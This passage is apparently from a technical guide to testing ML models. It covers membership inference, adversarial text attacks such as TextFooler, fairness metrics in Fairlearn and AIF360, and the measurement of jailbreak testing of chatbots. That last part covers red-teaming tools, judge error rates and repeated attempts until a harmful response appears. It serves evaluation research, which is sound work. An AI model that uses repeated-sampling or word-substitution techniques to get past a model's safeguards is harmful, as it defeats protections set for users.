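The outlier attack has the lowest accuracy of the first three but finds by far the most members. The loss attack is good only at identifying non-members. It was always correct when it labeled the 1% of images with the highest loss as non-members, but was correct 48% of the time when it labeled the 1% with the lowest loss as members.

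LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues developed, does better because it accounts for how easy each record is to classify. A model may be confident about an easy picture of a car whether or not it trained on it, so high confidence alone is weak evidence that the picture was in the training data. LiRA trains many shadow models, half with the record and half without. It converts each model's probability *p* for the correct class to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and fits a normal distribution to the values from each half. Suppose the values average 6 with the record and 3 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model gives 5.5, that value is about 20 times as likely for a member as for a non-member.

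ART's documentation doesn't list LiRA. Its learned attack resembles the early shadow-model attack in the table. ART's shadow-model tool trains three models by default, while Carlini and colleagues used 256 on CIFAR-10. If ART's attack performs like the early one, it finds about one member for every 28 that LiRA finds at the same false positive rate, even though the two attacks' balanced accuracies differ by only four points. A low result from ART's attack is therefore weak evidence of privacy. Testers can set the learned attack to return probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and use them to calculate the true positive rate.

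### How much a well-trained model leaks

LiRA's figures also depend on how the developer trained the target. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated the attack with 256 shadow models on three kinds of CIFAR-10 network:

| Training | Test accuracy | Test loss ÷ training loss | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
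|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA tests | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% |
| With stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| The same, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |

Better training reduced the leak twentyfold and improved accuracy. The first network's accuracy was only six points lower on new images than on its training images, but its loss was 71 times higher. LiRA exploits this difference in the network's confidence. The loss ratio takes a minute to compute, so it is a sensible first check before training hundreds of shadow models.

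A low false positive rate can still produce mostly false accusations when members are rare. If 100 of 10,000 people are in the training data, an attack with the second network's rates identifies about three of them and wrongly accuses about ten others. An outside attacker also has to set the threshold using shadow models, which don't match the target exactly. Jebreel and Sánchez aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% on the second kind of network and got 0.033% on average. On average, 91% of the accusations were correct when one candidate in ten was a member, and 67% were correct when one in a hundred was.

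These are good reasons to doubt an outsider's claim about a named person, but they matter less to a developer testing their own model, who knows which records were in the training data and wants to know the worst case. Even a developer should be cautious about which records a single run flags, because at very low false positive rates the list changes greatly when the models are retrained.

Testing a model with attacks cannot prove that it keeps its training data private or that it is robust. Differential privacy can provide a privacy guarantee by limiting how much any one record affects training and adding noise, but it takes more computing time and makes the model less accurate.

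### Attribute inference

In attribute inference, the attacker has most of a person's record and uses the model to guess a missing field, such as a diagnosis. The tester hides that field and measures how often the attack guesses it correctly.

An attribute inference attack may score highly for reasons unrelated to the model, because age, medication and postcode can be enough to predict a diagnosis. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) therefore includes a baseline, described under *attribute inference*, that predicts the hidden field from the other fields without using the model. If the baseline is right 80% of the time and the attack 82%, access to the model has added two percentage points.

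## Adversarial testing of language models

The attacks described so far change numbers, such as a pixel's brightness or an applicant's income. Text consists of words and characters, so an attacker can't move a hundredth of the way from "good" to "fine". A change to text also can't be too small to see. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different pieces of text are never completely indistinguishable.

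A tester can still count the changed words, which amounts to an ℓ0 norm, but a low count doesn't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" alters one word and the whole sense of the line. Text attacks therefore rely on constraints as well as, or instead of, a perturbation budget. Morris and colleagues sort these into four kinds:

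- the altered text must keep its meaning;
- it must not contain new grammatical errors;
- it must share most of its characters or words with the original;
- readers must not suspect that anyone has tampered with it.

The threat model determines which of these matter. Someone who wants to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar, while someone who distributes an illegal PDF doesn't need to hide the changes, because the readers want the document anyway.

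### One sentence through TextAttack

TextAttack builds attacks from four interchangeable parts. The goal function determines whether an attack has succeeded, the transformation generates possible changes to the text, the constraints rule out unsuitable ones, and the search method determines which changes to try and in what order. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) used these parts to recreate 16 published attacks.

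Their example is the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor". A sentiment classifier based on BERT, a language model from Google, labels it positive with 99% confidence. The attack is TextFooler, whose goal is any wrong label. It works as follows:

1. The search method deletes each word in turn and measures how far the score for "positive" falls. This ranks the words by importance, and "perfect" presumably comes first. "By" and "the" are off limits, because TextAttack's recipes don't replace very common words.
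2. The transformation looks up the 50 nearest neighbours of "perfect" in a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers. This embedding places synonyms close together and antonyms far apart.
3. The constraints reject any neighbour that is a different part of speech or has a cosine similarity to "perfect" below 0.5. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.) A second model compares the whole sentences, which must have a similarity of at least 0.878.
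4. The search method tries the remaining words. If none changes the label, it keeps the one that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

Here one substitution is enough. The classifier labels "Spotless performance by the actor" negative, with a confidence that rounds to 100%.

Interchangeable parts let a tester find out why one attack beats another. TextFooler's developers reported that it succeeded more often than an earlier attack, which used a genetic algorithm to combine and mutate the most promising texts, but TextFooler also had looser constraints. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods TextFooler's constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 95.0% of film reviews and TextFooler's search on 91.1%. TextFooler's search was therefore not more effective, but it needed only 77 queries per review, compared with about 3,226 for the genetic algorithm.

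### Do readers still see the same meaning?

Morris and colleagues showed people the original and altered texts and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. The researchers then raised TextFooler's minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, the levels at which people generally agreed, and added a grammar checker. The success rate collapsed:

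| Reviews | Meaning rating, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB films | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp businesses | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes films | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |

The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Removing it raised the stricter attack's success rate on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%. A text attack's success rate therefore depends heavily on the similarity threshold the tester chooses.

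In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached the harsher conclusion that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. They estimated this range from people's ratings of single word changes. Raters who saw the surrounding text found 24% of TextFooler's changes acceptable. Hauser and colleagues then assumed that an attack is valid only if every change in it is, and that the changes are independent. A text with three changes would therefore have a 1.4% chance of being valid (0.24³).

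More adversarial texts count as valid if readers only have to agree on the label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran nine attacks from TextAttack and asked 378 people whether each review was positive or negative. Participants labelled 71.9% of the altered texts correctly, compared with 88.8% of the originals. Accuracy varied widely by attack. Participants correctly labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, not significantly below the figure for the originals, but only 55.4% for two other attacks, little better than guessing. They also suspected a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals.

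TextFooler can do well in one study and badly in another, depending on whether its word changes must preserve a review's meaning or only its verdict. A changed word may alter the meaning but not the verdict, and a sentiment classifier that gets such a review wrong has made a real mistake. An attacker who wants people to read and believe the altered text, as in fake news, has to meet the stricter standard of preserving meaning.

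Not every attack damages the text this much. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that people were only 2% less accurate on IMDB reviews altered by its own method than on the originals. But some recent checks use an easier test, which a text can pass even if its meaning has changed. In *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), which studies rewrites that evade detectors of AI-written text, annotators confirmed that at least 92% of 300 rewrites were fluent and stayed on topic.

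In an example from *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tests language models as peer reviewers, TextFooler changed "the model" to "the paragon". The wording is odd, but a reader can still work out the meaning. BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which reads smoothly but means the opposite.

### Testing a model that writes its own answers

A program can check whether a classifier's label has changed, but a chatbot's answer has no single correct version to compare it with, so the tester has to define what counts as a failure. The usual test sends requests that the model should refuse, or inputs meant to manipulate the model into doing something its user didn't ask for. A judge then decides whether each attack succeeded. The judge can be a person, a rule that looks for certain phrases, or another language model.

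The test requests also need checking. One published set contains 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared the set's ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two harmless requests. Answering the harmless requests raises a model's attack success rate, even though those answers are not failures.

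Four open-source tools divide this work in different ways:

- garak, from NVIDIA, sends themed sets of prompts called probes and logs each prompt and response. Programs called detectors mark the responses as passes or failures.
- PyRIT, from Microsoft, can also hold conversations over several turns. It stores the messages in a database and scores them with rules, a language model or a person.
- HarmBench is a benchmark with a fixed list of 400 harmful requests and its own classifier as the judge, so that different laboratories can compare results.
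- LLMart, from Intel, is closest to ART. It uses the model's gradients, so the tester needs the model's weights, and it measures how likely the model is to produce a response chosen in advance.

Owotogbe and colleagues classed LLMart as active but found that support for language models was still limited across the toolkits they studied. A low attack success rate on any tool's standard prompts is weak evidence of safety, because published defences have proved weaker under adaptive testing than their developers claimed.

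### When the judge is wrong

Let *a* be the true share of harmful responses, *t* the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. With one response per request, the success rate that the tester can expect to report is

> *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both produce harmful responses half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. These counts, for 100 responses from each model, match their figures:

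| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

Model B looks 14 points worse, although the two models are equally safe. A fair comparison therefore requires the judge's false positive and false negative rates, measured separately for each model and each attack, and not just its overall accuracy.

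False alarms distort the reported rate most when harmful responses are rare. If only 2% of model A's responses were harmful, the same judge would flag about 17% of them, and only one flagged response in eleven would be harmful. A tester who has estimated *t* and *f* from a sample labelled by people can reverse the formula by subtracting *f* from the reported rate and dividing the result by *t* − *f*. Here, (0.172 − 0.16) / 0.60 gives the true rate of 0.02, or 2%.

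In *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence for models that process audio, people checked a judge's decisions on 500 responses. The judge had wrongly flagged 43 responses as unsafe and missed three unsafe ones, so it overstated the share of unsafe responses in this sample by 8 percentage points. All 43 wrongly flagged responses began with a clear refusal and then discussed the subject harmlessly, for instance by explaining why the request was dangerous.

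*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four widely used judges, including HarmBench's classifier, performed on average only slightly better than chance. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% on one model's answers to unaltered requests. But people had labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The result therefore applies to difficult cases, and the judges' accuracy over all responses would be higher because these include many more plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

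Of the 6,642 responses StrongREJECT had flagged, people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% were false alarms. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but its other counts fit these numbers.) Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously but were wrong.

### How many attempts?

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can fail once and succeed later. Many studies count a request as a success for the attacker if any response to it succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

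> 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 90 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.6% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta, reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack used the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the second had only one response. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these rates measure different things and can't be used to tell which attack is better.

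They also tested repetition alone by sending the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, without any attack and with a setting that makes responses more random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap isn't exact. Still, a new attack should have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

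Testers can't predict the success rate over many attempts from the average success rate for one attempt. Suppose the average over 100 requests is 1%. If every request has a 1% chance, about 60 of them will succeed at least once in 90 attempts each. If one request always works and the others never do, only that one will succeed, however many attempts the tester makes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each request its own probability of success and models how these probabilities vary.

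Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, an attack that never produces a harmful response will have a reported success rate of about 60% after 90 attempts. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that takes up to 10,000 samples per request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

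They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged responses are harmful and the judge's errors are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five flagged responses is harmful. The real chance is probably lower, because a judge that wrongly flags one response to a request may wrongly flag the next for the same reason.

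*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as successful only if every attempt succeeds, whereas the usual rule requires only one success. If each of five independent attempts has a 50% chance of succeeding, the expected success rate is 97% under the usual rule and 3% under the stricter one. The usual rule suits a developer who wants to prevent even one harmful answer, while the stricter rule measures how reliably an attack works.

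Giving attacks the same number of attempts doesn't guarantee that they are tested on equal terms. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that attacks can differ in the computation they need for each response, and that stopping as soon as the judge reports a success changes which responses the model generates. Reports of success rates should therefore include the number of attempts, the stopping rule, the model's randomness setting and the judge's error rates.

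## How fairness toolkits test a model

A fairness toolkit counts a model's failures separately for each group of people and compares the groups, whereas the tests described so far count failures without regard to whom they affect. The two best-known fairness toolkits are Fairlearn, a Python library that began at Microsoft in 2018, and IBM's AIF360.

*Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on two kinds of harm. Allocation harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds something, such as a loan or a job interview. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for one group, as when a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with one accent. The tester measures both in much the same way, by choosing a rate that reflects the harm and comparing it across groups.

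### What goes in and what comes out

ART and Foolbox have to run the model, often thousands of times. Fairlearn needs only three lists of equal length, which hold each person's true outcome, the model's prediction and the person's value of the protected attribute (Fairlearn's term is "sensitive feature"). In simplified form:

```
table = MetricFrame(
    metrics            = {selection_rate, true_positive_rate,
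                          false_positive_rate, count},
    y_true             = repaid,
    y_pred             = approved,
    sensitive_features = group)

print table.by_group        # one row for each group
print table.difference()    # largest gap for each metric
```

`MetricFrame` splits people by group and calculates each metric for each group. Other functions reduce the resulting table to a single number. None of this code runs the model, so it could also compare human loan officers' decisions across groups.

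AIF360 takes this information as two datasets, one with the true labels and one with the predicted labels. The user also has to state which label is favourable and which groups are privileged, meaning they have historically had a systematic advantage. The privileged group depends on the application. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) treats men as privileged in census data on income, but women as privileged in data on reoffending.

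AIF360 subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's, so a negative result usually means the privileged group does better. Fairlearn subtracts the lowest rate from the highest, so its result is never negative and doesn't show which group is worse off. The user has to look at the table to find out. But Fairlearn can compare any number of groups at once. Bellamy and colleagues divided the people in the census data into white and non-white, which hides any differences among the non-white groups.

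A summary based on the highest and lowest rates can depend on very few people. Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* gives an example with 18 people in three groups, where false positive rates range from 0% to 100%. The 100% rate is based on two people and the 0% rate on one, so Fairlearn recommends including the counts.

### Two hundred loan applicants

Suppose 100 people from group A, the privileged group, and 100 from group B apply for a loan. Here, a positive prediction is an approval and a positive outcome is repayment.

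| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 54 | 30 |
| Would repay, refused | 6 | 10 |
| Would not repay, approved | 8 | 12 |
| Would not repay, refused | 32 | 48 |

A real bank couldn't complete this table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It would have to estimate those outcomes or use a substitute measure, and any metric that uses true outcomes would be only as reliable as that estimate or substitute.

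Let *Y* be the true outcome, Ŷ the model's decision and *G* the group. Four rates describe how the model treats each group:

| Rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 62% | 42% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 54/60 = 90% | 30/40 = 75% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 8/40 = 20% | 12/60 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 54/62 = 87% | 30/42 = 71% |

> approval rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | *G*)
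>
> TPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G*)
>
> FPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G*)
>
> PPV = P(*Y* = 1 | Ŷ = 1, *G*)

The TPR is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model approves, and the PPV is the share of approved applicants who repay. The usual fairness metrics compare these rates:

| Metric | Formula | Result | If the groups are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | approval rate of B − approval rate of A | −0.20 | 0 |
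| Disparate impact ratio | approval rate of B ÷ approval rate of A | 0.68 | 1 |
| Equal opportunity difference | TPR of B − TPR of A | −0.15 | 0 |
| Average odds difference | average of the TPR and FPR differences | −0.075 | 0 |
| Equalized odds difference | larger of the TPR and FPR differences, ignoring sign | 0.15 | 0 |

A model satisfies demographic parity, also called statistical parity, if its approval rates are equal across groups. It satisfies equal opportunity if the true positive rates are equal, and equalized odds if the false positive rates are equal too. The loan model satisfies none of these. Its equalized odds difference comes entirely from creditworthy applicants, since it refuses 10% of them in group A and 25% in group B.

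The first two metrics in the table do not use repayment outcomes, so AIF360 can also apply them to the true labels before anyone trains a model. The repayment rates of 60% and 40% give a statistical parity difference of −0.20, the same as for the approvals, so the model has reproduced the gap in the data. Testers often compare the disparate impact ratio with 0.8, a threshold from US employment law that rarely suits other uses.

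The average odds difference can hide a problem because opposite differences cancel out. If the model approved 21 of the 60 people in group B who would not repay, group B's FPR would rise to 35%. The two differences would then be −0.15 and +0.15, which average to zero. In a GitHub discussion about how Fairlearn should combine the two differences, one participant was "very surprised" that AIF360 let them cancel out. Fairlearn returns the larger difference by default, and AIF360 now lists a metric that does the same.

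As with the attack toolkits, a setup error can produce a misleadingly good score without a warning. Suppose the user's data codes both refusal and default as 1, as a bank's risk model might. The "true positive rate" is then the share of bad risks that the model refuses, which is 32 of 40 in group A and 48 of 60 in group B. Both rates are 80%, so the equal opportunity difference is zero, and it no longer reflects the creditworthy people whom the model refuses in group B.

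### Why the criteria conflict

The bank could equalise some of these rates, but not all of them. If *p* is the share of a group that would repay, then

> approval rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

If the bank raises the TPR in group B to 90% and keeps the FPR at 20%, the model satisfies equalized odds but approves 62% of group A and 48% of group B. Equalized odds therefore doesn't require equal approval rates, and Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* is wrong to describe it as stricter than demographic parity. A model can satisfy both only if the groups repay at the same rate, or if it approves people who would repay and people who wouldn't equally often, as a coin toss would.

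Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, describes a conflict with another criterion, predictive parity, which requires the PPV to be the same in every group. For a lender, this means that an approved applicant from either group is equally likely to repay. Four of the quantities above always obey the equation

> FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

The equation follows from counting people. For group A, the three factors are 60/40, 8/54 and 54/60. The 54s and 60s cancel, which leaves 8/40, or 20%. For group B, 40/60 × 12/30 × 30/40 equals 12/60, also 20%.

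If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ. If the bank wants a PPV and a TPR of 80% in each group, it must approve 48 good applicants and 12 bad ones in group A, and 32 good and 8 bad in group B. The FPR is then 30% in group A (12/40) and 13% in group B (8/60), so a bad applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to get a loan as one from group B.

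The conflict disappears if the groups repay at the same rate. The equation also allows an exception for a model that never approves a bad risk. Such a model could approve 30 of the 60 good applicants in group A and 20 of the 40 in group B, which gives both groups a PPV of 100%, a TPR of 50% and an FPR of zero. This model still refuses half the people who would repay, but few lenders can avoid every default. Its approval rates also differ, at 30% for group A and 20% for group B.

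Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that COMPAS rated black defendants who didn't reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who didn't. Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Both claims were accurate. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones had reoffended. Putting these rates into the equation, with equal PPV and TPR, gives an FPR about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS also identified a larger share of the black defendants who did reoffend.

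The difference in false positive rates can cause harm even when it follows from the arithmetic. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, and the false positive rates are 40% in one group and 20% in the other, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 2.4 months longer in the first group than in the second. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, so a tool that passes a statistical test can still cause unfair harm, depending on how people use it.

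### The same conflict for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for models that give a probability instead of a decision. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within groups, so that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 repay;
- balance for the positive class, so that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups;
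- balance for the negative class, so that people who would not repay also have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the model predicts every outcome perfectly or the groups have the same repayment rate. A short calculation with the loan applicants shows why. Let *u* be the average score of people who would repay and *v* the average score of people who wouldn't. The balance conditions make *u* and *v* the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its repayment rate:

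> group A: 0.6*u* + 0.4*v* = 0.6
>
> group B: 0.4*u* + 0.6*v* = 0.4

Adding the equations gives *u* + *v* = 1, and subtracting them gives *u* − *v* = 1. The only solution is *u* = 1 and *v* = 0, which is perfect prediction. If both groups had a 50% repayment rate, the two equations would be identical. Giving everyone a score of 0.5 would then satisfy all three conditions, although the scores would be useless for choosing between applicants.

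The exception for a model that never approves a bad risk doesn't apply to scores, because calibration also covers the applicants the model refuses. In that example, 30 of the 70 refused applicants in group A would repay, and 20 of the 80 in group B. If all the refused applicants in a group get the same calibrated score, that score is 0.43 in group A and 0.25 in group B. All the bad risks are among the refused applicants, so the average score of bad risks differs between the groups.

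Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can all hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the repayment rates are nearly equal. If the tester accepts larger violations, the predictions can be less accurate or the repayment rates further apart. The theorem covers any way of producing scores, including human judgement, so replacing the model with a loan officer would not remove the conflict.

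### Choosing a metric

Since a model usually can't satisfy every criterion, someone has to decide which matters most. Fairlearn suggests demographic parity when the recorded outcomes are biased, or when they are accurate but reflect an injustice. In other cases, demographic parity may not be a useful measure of fairness. It also doesn't measure how well the model chooses people within each group. A company could hire from two groups at the same rate but select carefully from one and carelessly from the other, then cite the second group's poor results as evidence against hiring from it.

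Equalized odds and equal opportunity would detect this kind of careless selection, but both depend on the recorded outcomes being correct. Equal opportunity also doesn't count false positives, so it is a poor choice where they do serious harm, as in predictions of reoffending.

A fairness metric can also give different results for a whole institution and for its parts. At the University of California, Berkeley, men who applied to graduate school in 1973 were more likely to get in than women. But women tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into. According to Fairlearn's account of the study, only four of 85 departments showed bias against women, and six showed bias against men. A statistical parity difference calculated across all departments would have wrongly suggested that departments were generally biased against women.

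Users of either toolkit have to make these choices themselves. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 practitioners try both toolkits on a model for allocating tutoring to students. The practitioners wanted more help relating the metrics to a real setting and explaining the results to non-technical colleagues. Some misused the toolkits, which Deng and colleagues attribute largely to the limited time employers allow for fairness work. They also note that IBM advises using AIF360 only for allocation or risk assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes.

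### Similar treatment for similar people

All the metrics so far compare group averages, so they can't show whether the model treats two particular people consistently. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar treatment. Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors expressed this in 2012 as a limit on how differently a model may treat any two people, *u* and *v*:

> *D*(*M*(*u*), *M*(*v*)) ≤ *d*(*u*, *v*)

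Here *M*(*u*) gives the probability of each decision for person *u*, *D* measures how far apart two people's probabilities are, and *d* measures how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision. The limit applies to probabilities because a strict cutoff would break it. Two applicants with almost identical incomes could fall on opposite sides of the cutoff and have approval probabilities of 0 and 1.

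The difficulty is defining *d*. Suppose two applicants' incomes differ by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they live in different postcodes. The model gives one an 80% chance of approval and the other 50%. If *d* counts only income, the difference of 0.30 in their chances exceeds the limit of 0.02, so the treatment counts as unfair. If *d* adds 0.40 for a different postcode, the limit rises to 0.42 and the same treatment counts as fair. Where postcodes follow ethnic lines, this choice largely determines whether the test can detect discrimination. Income raises a similar problem, because an income of 30,000 in one group may reflect the same ability to repay as 35,000 in another.

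The definition doesn't require a protected attribute, but people must agree on *d*, which may be just as hard as agreeing on a group metric. Given a *d*, a tester can use attack methods to search for pairs of people for whom the model breaks the limit.

AIF360 has a simpler metric called consistency, which compares each person's label with the labels of the people whose features are closest. Distance between features is a crude measure of similarity. Like perturbation budgets for tabular data, it also depends on how the user scales each column. A model that refuses everyone gets a perfect consistency score because it gives everyone the same label.

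### Reducing the differences

Both toolkits can also change a model or its data to improve the metrics, before, during or after training.

Before training, AIF360's reweighing method gives each combination of group and outcome its own weight. In the loan example, the 60 people in group A who repay and the 60 in group B who don't would each count as 0.83 of a person, and everyone else as 1.25. Both groups would then have a weighted repayment rate of 50%. Bellamy and colleagues used reweighing to shrink the gap between women and men in the census test data from −0.2021 to −0.0119. These figures describe the weighted data, so the user must still measure the gap in a trained model's decisions.

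During training, Fairlearn can minimise a model's error subject to a limit on the difference between groups. Both toolkits also offer adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to infer the protected attribute from the model's predictions, while training the model to prevent this. The method doesn't use adversarial examples, despite its name.

After training, Fairlearn can set a separate approval threshold for each group. The bank could lower the threshold for group B until the model approves 36 of its 40 creditworthy applicants, which would satisfy equal opportunity. The lower threshold would probably also approve more applicants who aren't creditworthy, so the false positive rates would no longer match. Such methods need only the model's outputs, so they can be used on a model that the user can't retrain.

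In Bellamy and colleagues' tests on the census data, with race as the protected attribute, reweighing improved fairness with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification, which changes uncertain decisions in favour of the unprivileged group, also improved fairness considerably but reduced accuracy much more. Weerts and colleagues warn that no method can fully "de-bias" a system, and that the right response may be not to deploy it.

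### Current state of the toolkits

Fairlearn has had independent governance since 2021 and is still active. Its developers released version 0.13.0 on 19 October 2025 and version 0.14.0 on 7 June 2026, according to piwheels' *fairlearn*. Most of the changes listed in Fairlearn's *v0.14.0* are maintenance, such as support for Python 3.13.

AIF360 has largely stopped changing. Its latest release, 0.6.1, came out on 8 April 2024, according to piwheels' *aif360* page. In June 2026, ecosyste.ms showed 210 open issues and no code changes for more than a year. AIF360 would therefore count as inactive under the 180-day rule that Owotogbe and colleagues applied to robustness toolkits.

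Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) found in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* that 53% of fairness projects become inactive within three years, a somewhat faster decline than Owotogbe and colleagues estimated for robustness toolkits.

AIF360's metrics are still usable because a difference between two rates needs no updating and a user can check it by hand. The mitigation methods are more likely to break because some depend on other packages that keep changing. The installation instructions in OECD's *AI Fairness 360* list these packages, including ART, as optional extras.

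## How robustness and fairness evaluation differ in practice

A bank might want to test one loan model for both robustness and fairness, because applicants may inflate their income to get a loan and the model may refuse creditworthy people from one group more often than from another. Almost every step of the two tests is different, though both produce a percentage.

| Step | Robustness test | Fairness test |
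|---|---|---|
| Question | Can an attacker change the decision within a stated budget? | Do decisions or errors differ between groups? |
| Data | Inputs with correct answers, and limits on what may change | Decisions, each person's group and, for most metrics, true outcomes |
| Access | A model that the tester can run, with gradients for white-box attacks | A table of past decisions |
| Computation | A separate search for every input | Counting and division |
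| Reading of the result | An upper limit on robust accuracy | An estimate that can be too high or too low |
| Pass mark | None in general use | A few conventions, such as a ratio of 0.8 |
| Repetition | When the model changes or a better attack appears | When the model, the applicants or the use of the decisions changes |

Missing data or access can rule out either test. If the bank never recorded applicants' ethnicity, it can still attack its model using old applications, but it can't calculate an ethnic gap in approvals. An outside auditor with only a spreadsheet of decisions can compare groups but can't attack the model without access to it.

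Robustness evaluation also takes far more computation than fairness evaluation. Calculating the difference in true positive rates between two groups of loan applicants takes two divisions and a subtraction. If a tester runs AutoAttack on 1,000 images and the model still classifies 600 correctly, those 600 alone take over a million gradient steps and three million queries, because AutoAttack stops early only on images that it gets the model to misclassify.

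### A worst case and a difference between averages

For *n* test inputs, robust accuracy is

> (1/*n*) × Σᵢ min [*C*(*x*ᵢ + δ) = *y*ᵢ], where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The square bracket equals 1 if the model gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum covers every permitted change δ, so an input scores 0 if any one of those changes makes the model give a wrong answer. The formula then averages these worst-case scores over all the inputs.

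The equal opportunity difference compares two ordinary averages:

> average of Ŷ over creditworthy people in B − average of Ŷ over creditworthy people in A

Here Ŷ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Nobody alters the inputs, so the formula has no δ to search for.

The model in the loan example correctly classifies 164 of the 200 applicants, a clean accuracy of 82%. If an attack fools it on 44 of those 164, its robust accuracy is at most 60%, whichever group the 44 people belong to. The equal opportunity difference stays at −0.15 because it uses only the original applications.

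A robustness score is an upper limit because of the minimum in the first formula. Wrong labels or an unlucky choice of test inputs can raise or lower the score, but a weak attack can only raise it.

A fairness estimate can err in either direction. The model refused ten creditworthy people in group B. If the bank's records wrongly list five of them as people who would not repay, group B's measured true positive rate rises from 75% to 86% (30 out of 35), and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 4. If the records are instead wrong about five people the model rightly refused, listing them as creditworthy, the rate falls to 67% (30 out of 45), and the gap grows to 23 points.

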